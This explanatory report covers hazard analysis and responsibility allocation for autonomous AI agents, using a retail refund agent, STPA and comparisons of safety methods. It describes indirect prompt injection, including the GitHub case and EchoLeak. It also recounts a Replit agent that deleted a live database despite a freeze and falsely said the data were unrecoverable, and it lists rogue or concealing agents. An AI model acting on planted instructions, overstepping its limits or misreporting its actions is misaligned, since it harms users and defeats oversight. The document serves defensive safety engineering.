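# Hazard identification and responsibility allocation for deploying autonomous AI agents

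## Autonomous agents and the parties to a deployment

An AI agent is a system, built around a language model, that plans and takes actions through software tools to reach a goal someone has set. A chatbot can tell a customer how refunds work, while an agent with the right tools can pay the refund, change the customer's record and send a confirmation email. Companies already use agents in customer support, healthcare and software development, as Hong, She and colleagues note in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), and often nobody reviews an action before it takes effect. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that business spending on the most advanced AI grew by over 300% in 2025, though the lead author's employer underwrites AI risks and has a stake in that growth.

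Anyone who wants to use such an agent has to work out in advance what it could do wrong, which engineers call hazard identification. They also have to settle who must prevent the harm and who pays if prevention fails. This could be the company that trained the model, the company that built the agent, the company that deployed it, or an insurer. The aviation, factory machinery and nuclear power industries have long dealt with both problems, but some of what they have learned depends on assumptions that do not hold for agents.

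### How an agent works

An online retailer might use an agent to handle 1,000 refund requests a day. The agent can read customer records, send email, and pay up to $200 on each request without approval; anything larger goes to a member of staff. It can therefore pay out at most $200,000 a day.

A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked. The agent's software assembles text for the model, known as the context, which contains the retailer's standing instructions, the customer's message, and a description of each tool with the inputs it needs. The model responds with more text, in this case a structured request to run the order-lookup tool on a certain order number. The software runs the lookup, adds the result to the context, and passes the context to the model again. In the second round the model may output a request to pay $60, and in the third a request to send a confirmation. The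 loop ends when the model produces a reply with no tool request.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle of planning, tool call and result. Many tools now connect to this cycle through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, which makes it easy to add more. In older automation, such as a conventional refund program, a programmer has written out every branch, but an agent's model determines in each round whether to call a tool, which one, and with what inputs, so nobody can work out the agent's steps from the code beforehand.

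Everything in the context can also influence what the model does next, including text that outsiders wrote. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, in which someone planted instructions in material that an agent would read. The agent, which was allowed to read files and publish code, then opened private files and published their contents. The refund agent can read customer records and send email, so it could similarly send one customer's record to another.

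What an agent can do depends on its credentials and permissions. A credential is a secret, such as a password or a digital key, that the agent's software uses to prove to another system which account it is using. A permission is something that system lets the account do, such as read a record without altering it or pay up to a certain sum. A payment service, for example, checks the account and the amount but not the reasoning behind the request. If the credential is valid and the permission covers the sum, the service sends the money.

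Instructions constrain an agent much less reliably than permissions do. Trout and colleagues list an incident in which a coding agent from the company Replit, instructed to freeze all changes, deleted a live database and then fabricated about 4,000 records. The freeze existed as text in the agent's context, but the agent's account still had permission to delete the database. The retailer's $200 limit can fail in the same way if it appears only in the instructions. It is enforced when the payment service, or a check in front of it, refuses any larger amount. The daily maximum of $200,000 holds only if the same check also refuses a second payment on any one request and any payment on the day's 1,001st request.

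Permissions can also be graded. Doshi and colleagues propose four tiers, with a program separate from the agent inspecting every tool call before it runs. Some calls run automatically, some are always blocked, and some wait for a person to confirm them. Others are required after another call, such as an email to attendees after every change to a meeting. The refund agent uses the automatic tier for refunds up to $200 and the confirmation tier for larger ones. This is an ordinary kind of business rule; Hong and colleagues give "refunds above $50 require approval" as a typical example.

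The refund agent is what Hong and colleagues call domain-specific, meaning it has a fixed range of tasks and only the tools those tasks need. General-purpose agents, such as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, can edit files, run commands and reach the internet. This distinction affects later safety work. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 tests of agent security and safety and found that 85% had no rule precise enough to verify. The rest all concerned domain-specific agents. It is possible to list most of what a refund agent must never do, but it is hard to know where such a list would end for an agent that may do anything on a computer.

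### How long agents work unattended

The best-known figures come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR lists the length of task each model can be expected to complete and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current set of tasks. According to Trout and colleagues, this length doubles roughly every four months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

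These lengths measure how long a skilled human would need for a task, not how long the agent runs. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It runs the agent several times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The "time horizon" is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. Agents that succeed usually finish several times faster than the human did.

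A 50% success rate is also far below what a retailer would accept from software that pays out money. METR publishes an 80% horizon too, but not a 99% one, because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Its tasks are more self-contained and better specified than most jobs, and they are mostly in software, machine learning or security.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works per turn, from a person's message until the agent stops. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Much longer runs are possible, though the median is closer to daily use. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI speeding up its own development), the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez cites a showcase example from late 2025,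 when Anthropic said its model could work alone for more than 30 hours on building a messaging app.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is more useful for deciding whether to leave an agent alone, because it estimates how often agents finish real work without help. In October 2026, the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of cases when they monitored a model's training, but in only 25% when they wrote code for the systems that run models. Kelly Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested six leading models on the group's own work tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

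None of these numbers fits the refund agent very well. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and by the same logic the agent's day is a thousand short tasks. The important measures for the agent are its error rate and how soon someone notices a mistake. If it gets 99% of requests right, it makes ten mistakes a day; at 99.9% it makes one. The agent also keeps running when nobody is at work. A fault that pays every claimant the full $200 costs up to $200,000 if someone checks the payments once a day, and up to $600,000 if it starts at the beginning of a three-day weekend when nobody checks.

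### Who the parties are

The *model provider* trains the underlying model and supplies access to it. The *agent developer* combines a model, instructions and tools into a working agent. The *operator* is the organisation that uses the agent and gives it access and tasks; EU law calls it the deployer. The *user* is the person whose requests the agent handles, a customer in the retailer's case but often an employee in others. A *third party* is a person or organisation that the agent affects without having agreed to its use. The *insurer* charges a premium and promises to pay for certain losses.

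Suppose the retailer bought its agent from a software firm, which built it on another company's model.

| Party | In the refund example | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The AI company behind the model | Text going to and from its model, as far as its contracts allow; not whether a refund was due | The model, its safety training, the terms of access |
| Agent developer | The software firm | The design, its own test results, and live logs if the retailer shares them | Instructions, tools, checks on tool calls, the choice of model |
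| Operator | The retailer | Payments, complaints, customer records | Permissions, credentials, staffing, and whether the agent runs at all |
| User | The customer with the cracked kettle | Their own exchange and its result | What they tell the agent |
| Third party | The recipient of a gift order, whose address the agent emails to a stranger | Usually nothing until the harm arrives | Nothing beforehand; they can complain or sue later |
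| Insurer | The company that covers the retailer | Whatever the retailer discloses or lets it test | Price, conditions and exclusions |

The retailer can see that a refund was paid but cannot inspect the model, while the provider, which can retrain the model, cannot check whether the kettle is sitting unbroken in the warehouse. An investigator may need records from three companies to reconstruct one bad refund.

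The provider still has a large influence on the outcome. In simulated customer-service tasks run by Hong and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o broke a security or safety requirement in 52% of runs, and the newer GPT-5 did so in 20%. A change of model could bring a retailer an improvement of that size, or conceivably a deterioration, even though the retailer had no part in designing the model. But the developer and the operator control the checks and permissions, so they are responsible for preventing the violations that remain. Hong and colleagues place the risk mainly on the operator when an agent acts for a company. Operators also have few providers to choose from, since three account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues.

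The insurer is the party furthest removed from the agent. Insurers have mostly relied on annual questionnaires that policyholders fill in about themselves, and Trout and colleagues want them to add audits, technical tests and usage data from the model providers. They cite one survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one business in five reported mature governance of autonomous agents. Such a gap would be expected if underwriters were judging systems they had never examined, but it is only suggestive because the surveys asked different people different questions.

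Insurers use "third party" more broadly, to mean anyone other than the policyholder who has a claim, including a customer. A first-party loss is damage to the policyholder's own money, data or operations. The buyer of the kettle is a user of the agent, but she would become a third party in the insurance sense if she sued the retailer.

One company may hold several of these roles. A retailer that builds its own agent on a model it has bought is both developer and operator. Anthropic is both model provider and agent developer for Claude Code. When OpenAI's researchers use OpenAI's coding agents, OpenAI is also the operator, and its staff are the users. Roles can also shift after the sale. If the retailer rewrites the instructions that came with its refund agent, or connects a new tool, it takes over part of the developer's work, and the developer may not know what the agent can now reach. Several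 firms can also share a role, since the payment service and the email system usually come from separate suppliers.

### The usual order of safety work

Safety work on a system like this normally starts with a search for hazards, which are roughly states of the system that lead to a loss when conditions around it are bad enough. For the refund agent, one hazard is paying claims for missing parcels without checking the delivery record. The next step is to judge the risk: a handful of false claims a week is a nuisance, but a few hundred a day, after someone has posted the trick on a forum, is a serious loss. The retailer and the developer next reduce the risk, for instance by making the payment tool refuse any claim that the delivery record contradicts, or by lowering the $200 limit. They then decide who maintains the check, who reads the payment log each morning and who may switch the agent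 off, among other duties. The retailer either bears the remaining risk itself or pays an insurer to take it on. In practice, these steps have to be repeated because a safeguard can create a new hazard. For example, if the delivery lookup times out and returns an empty result, the new check may lead the model to treat the parcel as lost.

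## Hazard, and how it differs from risk, threat and failure

### Two definitions of hazard

Engineers use two main definitions of a hazard. The shorter one, from international standards, is a "potential source of harm". It appears in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write standards, and in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft of the new general standard for machine designers. The draft's examples include moving parts, electric arcs and objects that could fall. A designer can find many such hazards by walking around a machine and asking what might crush, cut or burn someone.

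The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss when conditions around the system are at their worst. It teaches System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in the interactions between controllers and what they control. In one example, a nuclear power plant releases radioactive material. Whether anyone dies depends partly on the wind and on how close people live, which the engineers may be unable to change. The handbook treats the release as the hazard because the engineers can control it.

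The refund agent only reads and writes data, so a physical inspection would find no hazards. Its payment credential could be called a potential source of harm, but it also makes every correct refund possible. A $60 payment for a cracked kettle and a $60 payment for an intact one are identical requests to the same tool. They differ in whether anything in the system has confirmed that the retailer owes the money, which is part of the system's state.

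The standards also define harm more narrowly. The machinery draft covers only injury and damage to health, while the ISO/IEC guide adds damage to property and the environment. A leaked home address is none of these, though it may lead to one of them. Leveson and Thomas let stakeholders decide which losses matter, and their examples include leaks of sensitive information and damage to reputation. Their definition therefore suits the agent better. The older definition in the standards is still useful for setting limits, because a cap on payments limits the damage an agent can do, much as a lower speed limits the force of a machine. A hazard analysis of an agent that controlled a warehouse robot would need both definitions.

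Leveson and Thomas add some rules for writing hazards down. Each one should describe the whole system rather than a component, and should link to at least one loss. Words such as "unsafe" are out, because they hide the condition that someone has to prevent. So are states that the system needs for its job: an aircraft in flight can crash, but nobody can ban flight. The handbook suggests no more than about seven to ten hazards to start with. A first list for the refund agent might be:

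- The system pays refunds without evidence that the retailer owes them (loss of money).
- The system sends customer data to people without checking their right to it (loss of privacy and reputation).
- The system leaves valid claims unanswered (loss of customers).
- The system's refund records disagree with its payments (loss of money that nobody notices).

Paying claims without evidence becomes expensive for the retailer only when claimants are dishonest, and the retailer cannot control who makes claims. This hazard is broader than failing to check the delivery record because it also covers claims about damaged or returned goods.

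### Risk, threat, vulnerability, fault and failure

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) criticizes AI developers for often using these words interchangeably. Most of the definitions below follow hers, but the definition of vulnerability is the one commonly used in computer security.

| Term | Meaning | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A state or condition that can lead to harm | The system pays without evidence |
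| Risk | The probability and severity of the harm | A few false claims a week, or hundreds a day |
| Threat | An event, often an attack, that could compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability | A customer hides instructions in a message |
| Vulnerability | A weakness that an attacker can exploit | The model may follow instructions in customers' text |
| Error | A mistaken human action, or an incorrect state of the system | A programmer misreads the rule for sale items |
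| Fault | The form the error takes in the software | The refund tool uses the full price instead of the sale price |
| Failure | The system stops doing what it should, or does it outside its specified limits | A customer who paid $60 gets $80 back |

Risk can change while the hazard stays the same. If the retailer lowers the agent's limit from $200 to $20, each false claim costs less, but the system still pays without evidence. Distinguishing the two is useful because the probability of a loss is hard to estimate. Khlaaf calls this an open problem, since a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Simulated runs like those of Hong and colleagues give failure rates for the situations they include, but a fraudster will look for one the tests left out. The retailer can name the hazard and block it without knowing how often it would lead to a loss, but will have more trouble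 deciding which of several hazards to fix first.

Threats belong to security, which tries to protect a system from hostile surroundings, whereas safety protects the surroundings from the system. Khlaaf says that a threat can count as a type of hazard, so a safety assessment can include an analysis of threats. Under Leveson and Thomas's definition of a hazard, an attacker fits better among the worst-case conditions outside the system. STPA slides from INCOSE, an association of systems engineers, apply that same definition to "hazard/vulnerability" as a single term. Treating the two as one works when only an attacker can bring about a loss, but many hazards can lead to a loss without one. A customer who falsely claims that a parcel is missing, for example, is dishonest but isn't attacking the software. The false claim is closer to what ISO/IEC calls reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use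 that the supplier didn't intend but that was easy to predict.

A loss can also occur without any failure. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries and turned off the engines, the ferries' motion triggered the devices. Nobody could drive the cars ashore, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The devices and the ferries had worked as designed. A list of component failures would have missed this hazard, and it would miss similar ones in an agent whose tools each work correctly but combine badly.

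### Safe and intended behaviour

Khlaaf's larger complaint is that AI developers often treat a system as safe if it does what people want, a property they call alignment. In engineering terms, she argues, a statement of what people want is a requirement, and safety work involves identifying what harm could follow even if the system meets it. Her example is a self-driving car that must get into the correct lane before a turn. The car could do so by forcing another driver to brake hard. A separate safety requirement therefore forbids it to cross a lane boundary if any other road user, travelling at a legal speed, would have to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

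The retailer might likewise want customers to see full details of every refunded order, and have the agent attach the order record to each confirmation. A customer buys a gift from a wish list, where the shop hides the recipient's address, and later asks for a refund. The agent refunds the correct amount and sends the buyer the order record, which includes the address. The agent has done what the retailer asked and the buyer has no complaint, but the recipient, a third party, has lost her privacy.

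An alignment researcher could object that a well-aligned agent would have left out the hidden address because the retailer never wanted to reveal it, and a good model might well do so. Khlaaf's answer is that well-meant specifications also cause unforeseen harms, so a system needs a risk assessment however good the intentions behind it are. This answer is most convincing when the model lacks the relevant fact, for instance because the order record does not mark the address as hidden. Better alignment would make some harms rarer, but the retailer would still have to find out what its records contain and where the agent can send them.

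### A badly framed instruction and a misleading text

Suppose 400 small claims are waiting on a Friday and a manager tells the agent to close them all by the evening. Paying is the quickest way to close a claim, so the agent pays every one, at a cost of up to $80,000. Whether the agent failed depends on the specification, because it followed the instruction literally but not as the manager intended. The error could equally be the manager's. In either case, the hazard is that the system can pay without evidence. Configuring the payment tool to require evidence would prevent most of the loss, and this can be done without deciding who was at fault.

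An agent can also go wrong because of something it reads. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term indirect prompt injection for attacks like the planted instructions on GitHub. It cites EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot that attackers could exploit without the victim clicking on anything. If someone tried an indirect prompt injection on the refund agent, the planted message would be the threat, and the model's tendency to follow it would be the vulnerability. The hazard would be that the system sends customer data to people without checking that they are entitled to it.

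That hazard exists even without an attacker. A confused customer might paste in an email from another shop that asks for their full order history to be sent to a certain address, and the agent might send it there. A search for threats could miss this case, but a tool that sends email only to the address on the customer's account would prevent both this leak and the one caused by an attacker.

Leung and colleagues also discuss the "lethal trifecta", programmer Simon Willison's name for a system that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The refund agent has all three and needs them to do its work. By Leveson and Thomas's rules, the combination is not a hazard, just as flight is not a hazard for an aircraft, but it is a good reason to look for related hazards.

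### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, a Replit agent building an app for Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). SaaStr's own account, *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, mentions eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr also admits there that it had not realised that the development and live versions of the app shared a single database.

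heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the agent ran a database command after the database appeared to be empty. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent produced a message saying that it had "panicked". A model composes such a message afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what led to the command. The agent also told him that he could not recover the data, which was false, and he restored it from a backup. The app was only a demonstration, though the data were real, and heise puts his loss at around 100 hours of work.

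Accounts differ on the invented records. Trout and colleagues describe them as a cover-up of the deletion. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin complained of fake data and fake reports before the deletion, and it lists a database of 4,000 fictional people as a separate error. The article follows Lemkin's posts day by day, so its version is probably more accurate, and the cover-up story is doubtful.

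The agent failed, in Khlaaf's sense, when it broke the freeze. But the hazard was that development work could change or erase live data. That hazard had existed since the app first held real data, before the agent did anything wrong, and it required no attacker. Without a backup, the loss could have been permanent.

The wording of the hazard affects the remedy. Someone who records it as "the agent ignores the freeze" will look for a more obedient model or a firmer warning, although Lemkin had already given the agent eleven warnings. Recording it as "development work can erase live data" leads instead to separating the databases, as Replit did. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post that NDTV reproduced that the deletion "should never be possible", and announced an automatic separation. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the company's current documentation, changes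 made during development no longer directly modify the live data of a published app. This protects the data even if the agent disobeys again, but it did not solve the problem of enforcing a freeze. SaaStr doubted that Replit's new features could do so, and Lemkin reported on 20 July that the agent had broken another freeze within seconds.

### Published lists of agent hazards

A company can use a published list instead of writing its own from scratch. The best known is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025), a software security organisation, compiled with input from more than 100 experts and offers as a starting point. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) summarises the ten entries. The last column of this table applies each entry to the refund agent.

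| OWASP entry | What goes wrong | When it matters for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden text redirects the agent | Always, since it reads customers' messages |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Always, since it can pay and send email |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent act beyond its intended scope | If its credentials open more than the refund account |
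| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone tampers with a component that the agent loads while running | If the developer connects outside tools |
| Unexpected code execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run harmful code | If it has a tool that runs code |
| Memory and context poisoning | False information changes the agent's behaviour long afterwards | If it keeps notes between requests |
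| Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged messages misdirect a group of agents | If it deals with other agents, such as a supplier's |
| Cascading failures | A false signal spreads through linked systems and grows | If stock or accounting systems act on its records |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful | For refunds above $200, which staff approve |
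| Rogue agents | The agent conceals things or acts on its own against its purpose | Depends mostly on the model, so the retailer cannot tell from the list of tools |

Trout and colleagues sort agent failures into four types. Reliability failures are inconsistent or wrong results, as when Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. Alignment failures occur when the agent pursues something other than what its developer or customer intended. Security vulnerabilities include a flaw in Lilli, an internal AI platform at the consulting firm McKinsey, that let an autonomous agent gain read and write access to the database within two hours. Multi-agent failures come from interaction between agents. In one study, two agents each correctly recognised a scam, but then agreed with each other instead of checking and became overconfident about the safety of the system they oversaw.

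These lists help find omissions, but they classify what goes wrong in general. Khlaaf objects that lists of AI harms do not show how a harm applies to a particular system, how likely it is there, or how to look for it. The Replit case supports her objection. Sotiropoulos and colleagues classify it as a rogue agent, and Trout and colleagues as an alignment failure. Both labels describe the agent's behaviour, and neither would have led SaaStr to the shared database. The wish-list leak is even harder to classify, because the agent did what the retailer wanted and nobody attacked it.

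The number of threats on a list is also a poor guide to danger. Leung and colleagues compiled 55 threats from OWASP and similar catalogues, but they acknowledge that many overlap and that the total depends partly on how finely they divided the threats.

Hazard lists are more useful to machine designers. Some ISO standards cover a single kind of machine and list its significant hazards and measures against them. Where such a standard fits, the manufacturer need not estimate the risk of each listed hazard again. ISO still requires the manufacturer to check that the standard suits the particular machine and covers all its hazards, and to assess any it leaves out. This works because machines of one kind have much the same dangerous parts wherever they are installed. But two retailers could install identical refund agents and have different hazards, if one let its agent email only the address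 on the customer's account and the other let its agent email any address a customer typed in.

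## Unsafe control actions: how hazards are found step by step

Hazards depend on the installation, so each retailer has to examine its own system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Murray and colleagues, 2026) calls this work risk identification and defines it as finding, recognising and describing risks. It lists methods such as consulting experts and thinking through plausible scenarios, and warns that not every method will suit every AI developer or deployer. Engineers in older industries use stricter procedures in which an analyst examines a system piece by piece, so the result depends less on what the analyst happens to think of.

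### Four established methods

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts of a system. The analyst lists the ways each part could fail and works out what would follow. The analyst then scores each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores to get its priority.

A fault tree starts with one unwanted event and works backwards to its causes, which the analyst joins with AND and OR. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, as Abdulkhaleq and Wagner recount in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015). Suppose the event is a refund for a "missing" parcel that in fact arrived. It requires a false claim (F) and a payment tool with no check of its own (N). It also requires either a delivery lookup that comes back empty (E)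 or an agent that skips the lookup (S):

F AND N AND (E OR S)

The smallest combinations that are enough to cause the event, known as minimal cut sets, are {F, N, E} and {F, N, S}. Both contain N, so a working check in the payment tool would prevent both combinations.

A bow-tie diagram puts the risk in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive controls go between the causes and the risk, and protective controls go between the risk and the consequences. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) had software developers each draw one.

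In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team goes through a process step by step. The team states what each step should do and then applies guide words, such as "no", "more" and "as well as", to find ways the step could deviate from this.

| Method | What the analyst asks | One line for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | How can this part fail, and what follows? | Delivery lookup times out; agent may pay a false claim; severity 5 × frequency 4 × difficulty of detection 8 = 160 |
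| Fault tree | Which combinations of causes produce this event? | Refund for a delivered parcel = false claim AND no check AND (empty lookup OR skipped lookup) |
| Bow-tie | What leads to this risk, what follows from it, and what stands in between? | Planted instruction → *filter on incoming text* → customer data goes to a stranger → *quick warning to the customer* → fraud |
| HAZOP | How could this step depart from its intention? | Confirmation email, "as well as": it contains the recipient's address as well as the refund amount |

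Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, considered all four methods for a study of AI coding agents but used none of them. They argue that fault trees and bow-ties trace harm back to a failed part and require a clear triggering event, and that FMEA covers parts one at a time. They also argue that HAZOP requires well-defined steps with a clear purpose.

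The wish-list leak supports their criticism of FMEA, because the gift recipient lost her privacy even though every part worked. Their case against HAZOP is weaker for an agent with a narrow job. The guide words "as well as" would help an analyst find the leak, provided someone has written down "send confirmation" as a step. Listing the steps in advance is easy for a refund agent, but a general-purpose agent chooses its steps as it works.

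### Losses, hazards and the control structure

STPA, the method that Leveson and Thomas teach, treats safety as a control problem. One part of a system gives commands, another carries them out, and information comes back. A command can be wrong for the circumstances even when nothing has broken. Thomas (2024) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*. The spacecraft's legs vibrated as they unfolded, which produced a touchdown signal, and the computer shut off the thrusters while the craft was still in the air.

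In the first of STPA's four stages, the analyst lists the losses and hazards. The retailer's first list already covers both, so the analyst only needs to label its items to link later findings to them. H1 is paying without evidence, H2 is sending customer data without checking the recipient's right to it, H3 is leaving valid claims unanswered, and H4 is refund records that do not match the payments.

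Each hazard gives a safety constraint that forbids it, such as "the system must not pay a refund without evidence that the retailer owes it". Carlucci and colleagues add two fallback constraints for each hazard. For H1, the first would be that if the system does pay without evidence, someone must notice and stop it. The second would be that after a loss, the retailer must trace the affected payments and correct what it can.

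Next comes the control structure, a model of who can command what and what each controller learns in return. Analysts usually draw it as boxes and arrows, but a table holds the same information:

| Controller | What it acts on | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Agent | Set instructions; suspend the agent | Daily payment log, complaints |
| Manager | Payment system | Set the $200 limit and other permissions | Account statements |
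| Agent | Payment system | Pay refund | Confirmation or error message |
| Agent | Customer | Ask for evidence; send confirmation | Messages, photographs |

STPA also gives each controller a process model, which is its picture of the current situation, and a control algorithm, which is how it chooses an action. The refund agent's process model of a claim comes mainly from its context. Its control algorithm is the language model and the retailer's instructions. The analyst cannot tell from the code which steps the agent will take, so they have to consider what the agent might do in each situation.

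The table shows that the agent cannot independently check whether a refund is owed. The payment system confirms only that the money has gone, and all the agent's evidence about the kettle comes from the person who wants the refund. The analyst would therefore add the delivery company and the warehouse, which can report whether a parcel arrived and whether a returned item came back.

Another analyst might draw the structure differently. Here the customer is someone the agent deals with, but customers also send text that can change what the agent does, so an analyst could reasonably list the customer as a controller. The analyst would then have to ask when a customer's message is an unsafe command, which leads directly to the problem of planted instructions. Carlucci and colleagues accept that analysts working from the same sources would probably produce different structures and different hazards.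 They consider this normal for such methods, which are meant to make judgements open to inspection. That defence is fair only if someone does inspect the judgements, so the retailer could have two people draw the structure separately and discuss every difference.

### Unsafe control actions for "pay refund"

In the third stage, the analyst examines whether each control action could create a hazard if the controller does not give it, gives it in the wrong circumstances, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. Thomas recommends a fixed wording that specifies the controller, whether it gives the command, the command itself, and the context. His example is a car's computer that gives the "shift to park" command while the vehicle is moving.

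| How it goes wrong | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not pay when the evidence shows that the retailer owes the money | H3 |
| Given wrongly | The agent pays for a missing parcel when the delivery record shows that it arrived | H1 |
| Given wrongly | The agent pays back the full price when the customer bought the item in a sale | H1 |
| Wrong time or order | The agent pays before the warehouse has received the returned item | H1 |
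| Wrong time or order | The agent pays after a member of staff has already refunded the order by phone | H1 |
| Wrong duration | The agent stops halfway through a set of refunds for a recalled product | H3 |
| Wrong duration | The agent keeps refunding the product without individual evidence after the recall has ended | H1 |

The context matters most in these entries because the agent can send the same request for a correct payment and an incorrect one. The contexts also show what the agent needs to know: the delivery record, the price the customer paid, what the warehouse has received, and what staff have refunded by phone. If the agent has no access to records of the phone refunds, the retailer can identify that gap before testing begins.

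People worried about fraud can easily neglect the row for actions not given. An agent that refused every claim would never pay a fraudster, but it would also refuse honest customers, and the retailer would soon lose them.

Duration fits this action less well, because a single payment happens all at once. Carlucci and colleagues left the duration column empty for all seven control actions they examined. Duration applies to the refund agent only if the analyst treats a batch of payments as one continuing action. H2 and H4 do not appear in the table because they would come from other actions, such as sending an email or updating a record, each of which needs its own table.

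### Two loss scenarios

The last stage looks for reasons why an unsafe control action might occur, or why a correct one might still end badly. Thomas divides the possibilities according to where control breaks down:

- The controller has correct information but gives an unsafe command.
- The controller's information is wrong, late or missing.
- The controller gives the right command, but it does not get through properly.
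- The right command gets through, but the system responds in an unsafe way.

Missing information could explain why the agent pays for a missing parcel when the delivery record shows that it arrived. If the delivery company's server is slow, the lookup times out and the tool returns an empty result. The tool also returns an empty result for a parcel that never arrived, so the agent pays. Under the resulting constraint, the lookup tool must report "no answer" and "no delivery" differently, and the payment tool must refuse a missing-parcel claim until the delivery company has answered. The engineer who maintains the agent's tools at the software firm owns this constraint.

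The same unsafe action could also happen when the information is correct. The lookup correctly shows that the parcel arrived, but the manager has told the agent to close every waiting claim by Friday evening. Better delivery data would not prevent this scenario. Thomas suggests asking what else the controller received that made the command appear reasonable, which here was the manager's instruction. The constraint is that an instruction to work faster must never change the evidence a payment requires. The retailer's head of customer service owns this constraint and must approve changes to the agent's instructions.

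An owner here is the person whose job is to keep a constraint in force. Ownership does not determine who is to blame or who pays if the constraint fails. Some constraints can become rules that software enforces on each tool call, as Doshi and colleagues showed with a calendar agent. The rule about Friday instructions also depends on people, because the head of customer service has to know that a manager wants to change something.

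Analysts who run out of scenarios can borrow from research on human error. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) takes twelve familiar causes of human mistakes and gives an equivalent of each for AI agents. The equivalent of fatigue is a context that holds more than the agent can process. The equivalent of pressure is a preference for speed over accuracy, which fits the Friday instruction. The paper does not test whether the list helps anyone find more hazards, but trying it takes little effort.

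### Time and results

An obvious objection to STPA is that it takes a lot of work. "Pay refund" alone produced seven unsafe control actions, each of which could have several explanations. Carlucci and colleagues found 22 unsafe control actions in a simple structure with three controllers, which led to about 250 loss scenarios. That was too many to be useful, so they grouped the scenarios into roughly 30 general types.

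*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) cites Leveson and Thomas for the opposite view, that STPA takes less time and fewer resources than traditional methods and finds more causes. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared STPA with FMEA and fault trees in a study of 21 students, most of whom had little experience of safety analysis. The students worked in three groups of seven on the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system, after two hours of training in each method.

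| Method | Share of all safety requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA took 23% longer than FMEA but produced 36% more requirements, so even these beginners produced slightly more requirements per minute with STPA. But sessions were limited to two hours, and the STPA groups used nearly all of that time, so they might have needed longer to finish properly.

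Each percentage in the table's first column of results is a method's share of everything the students reported, so the column shows which method produced the most requirements but not how many hazards all three missed. The experiment also had only nine group sessions, and none of the systems contained a language model. Few trials have compared these methods on AI agents, so the case for preferring STPA there rests mostly on the argument that agents often cause harm through combinations of parts that each work as intended, which STPA is designed to find.

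Thomas says his more structured way of building scenarios makes results depend less on who does the analysis and has always found cases that earlier analyses missed. He is less sure how it affects the time an analysis takes. Thomas helped develop STPA, and his slides include no measurements to support these observations.

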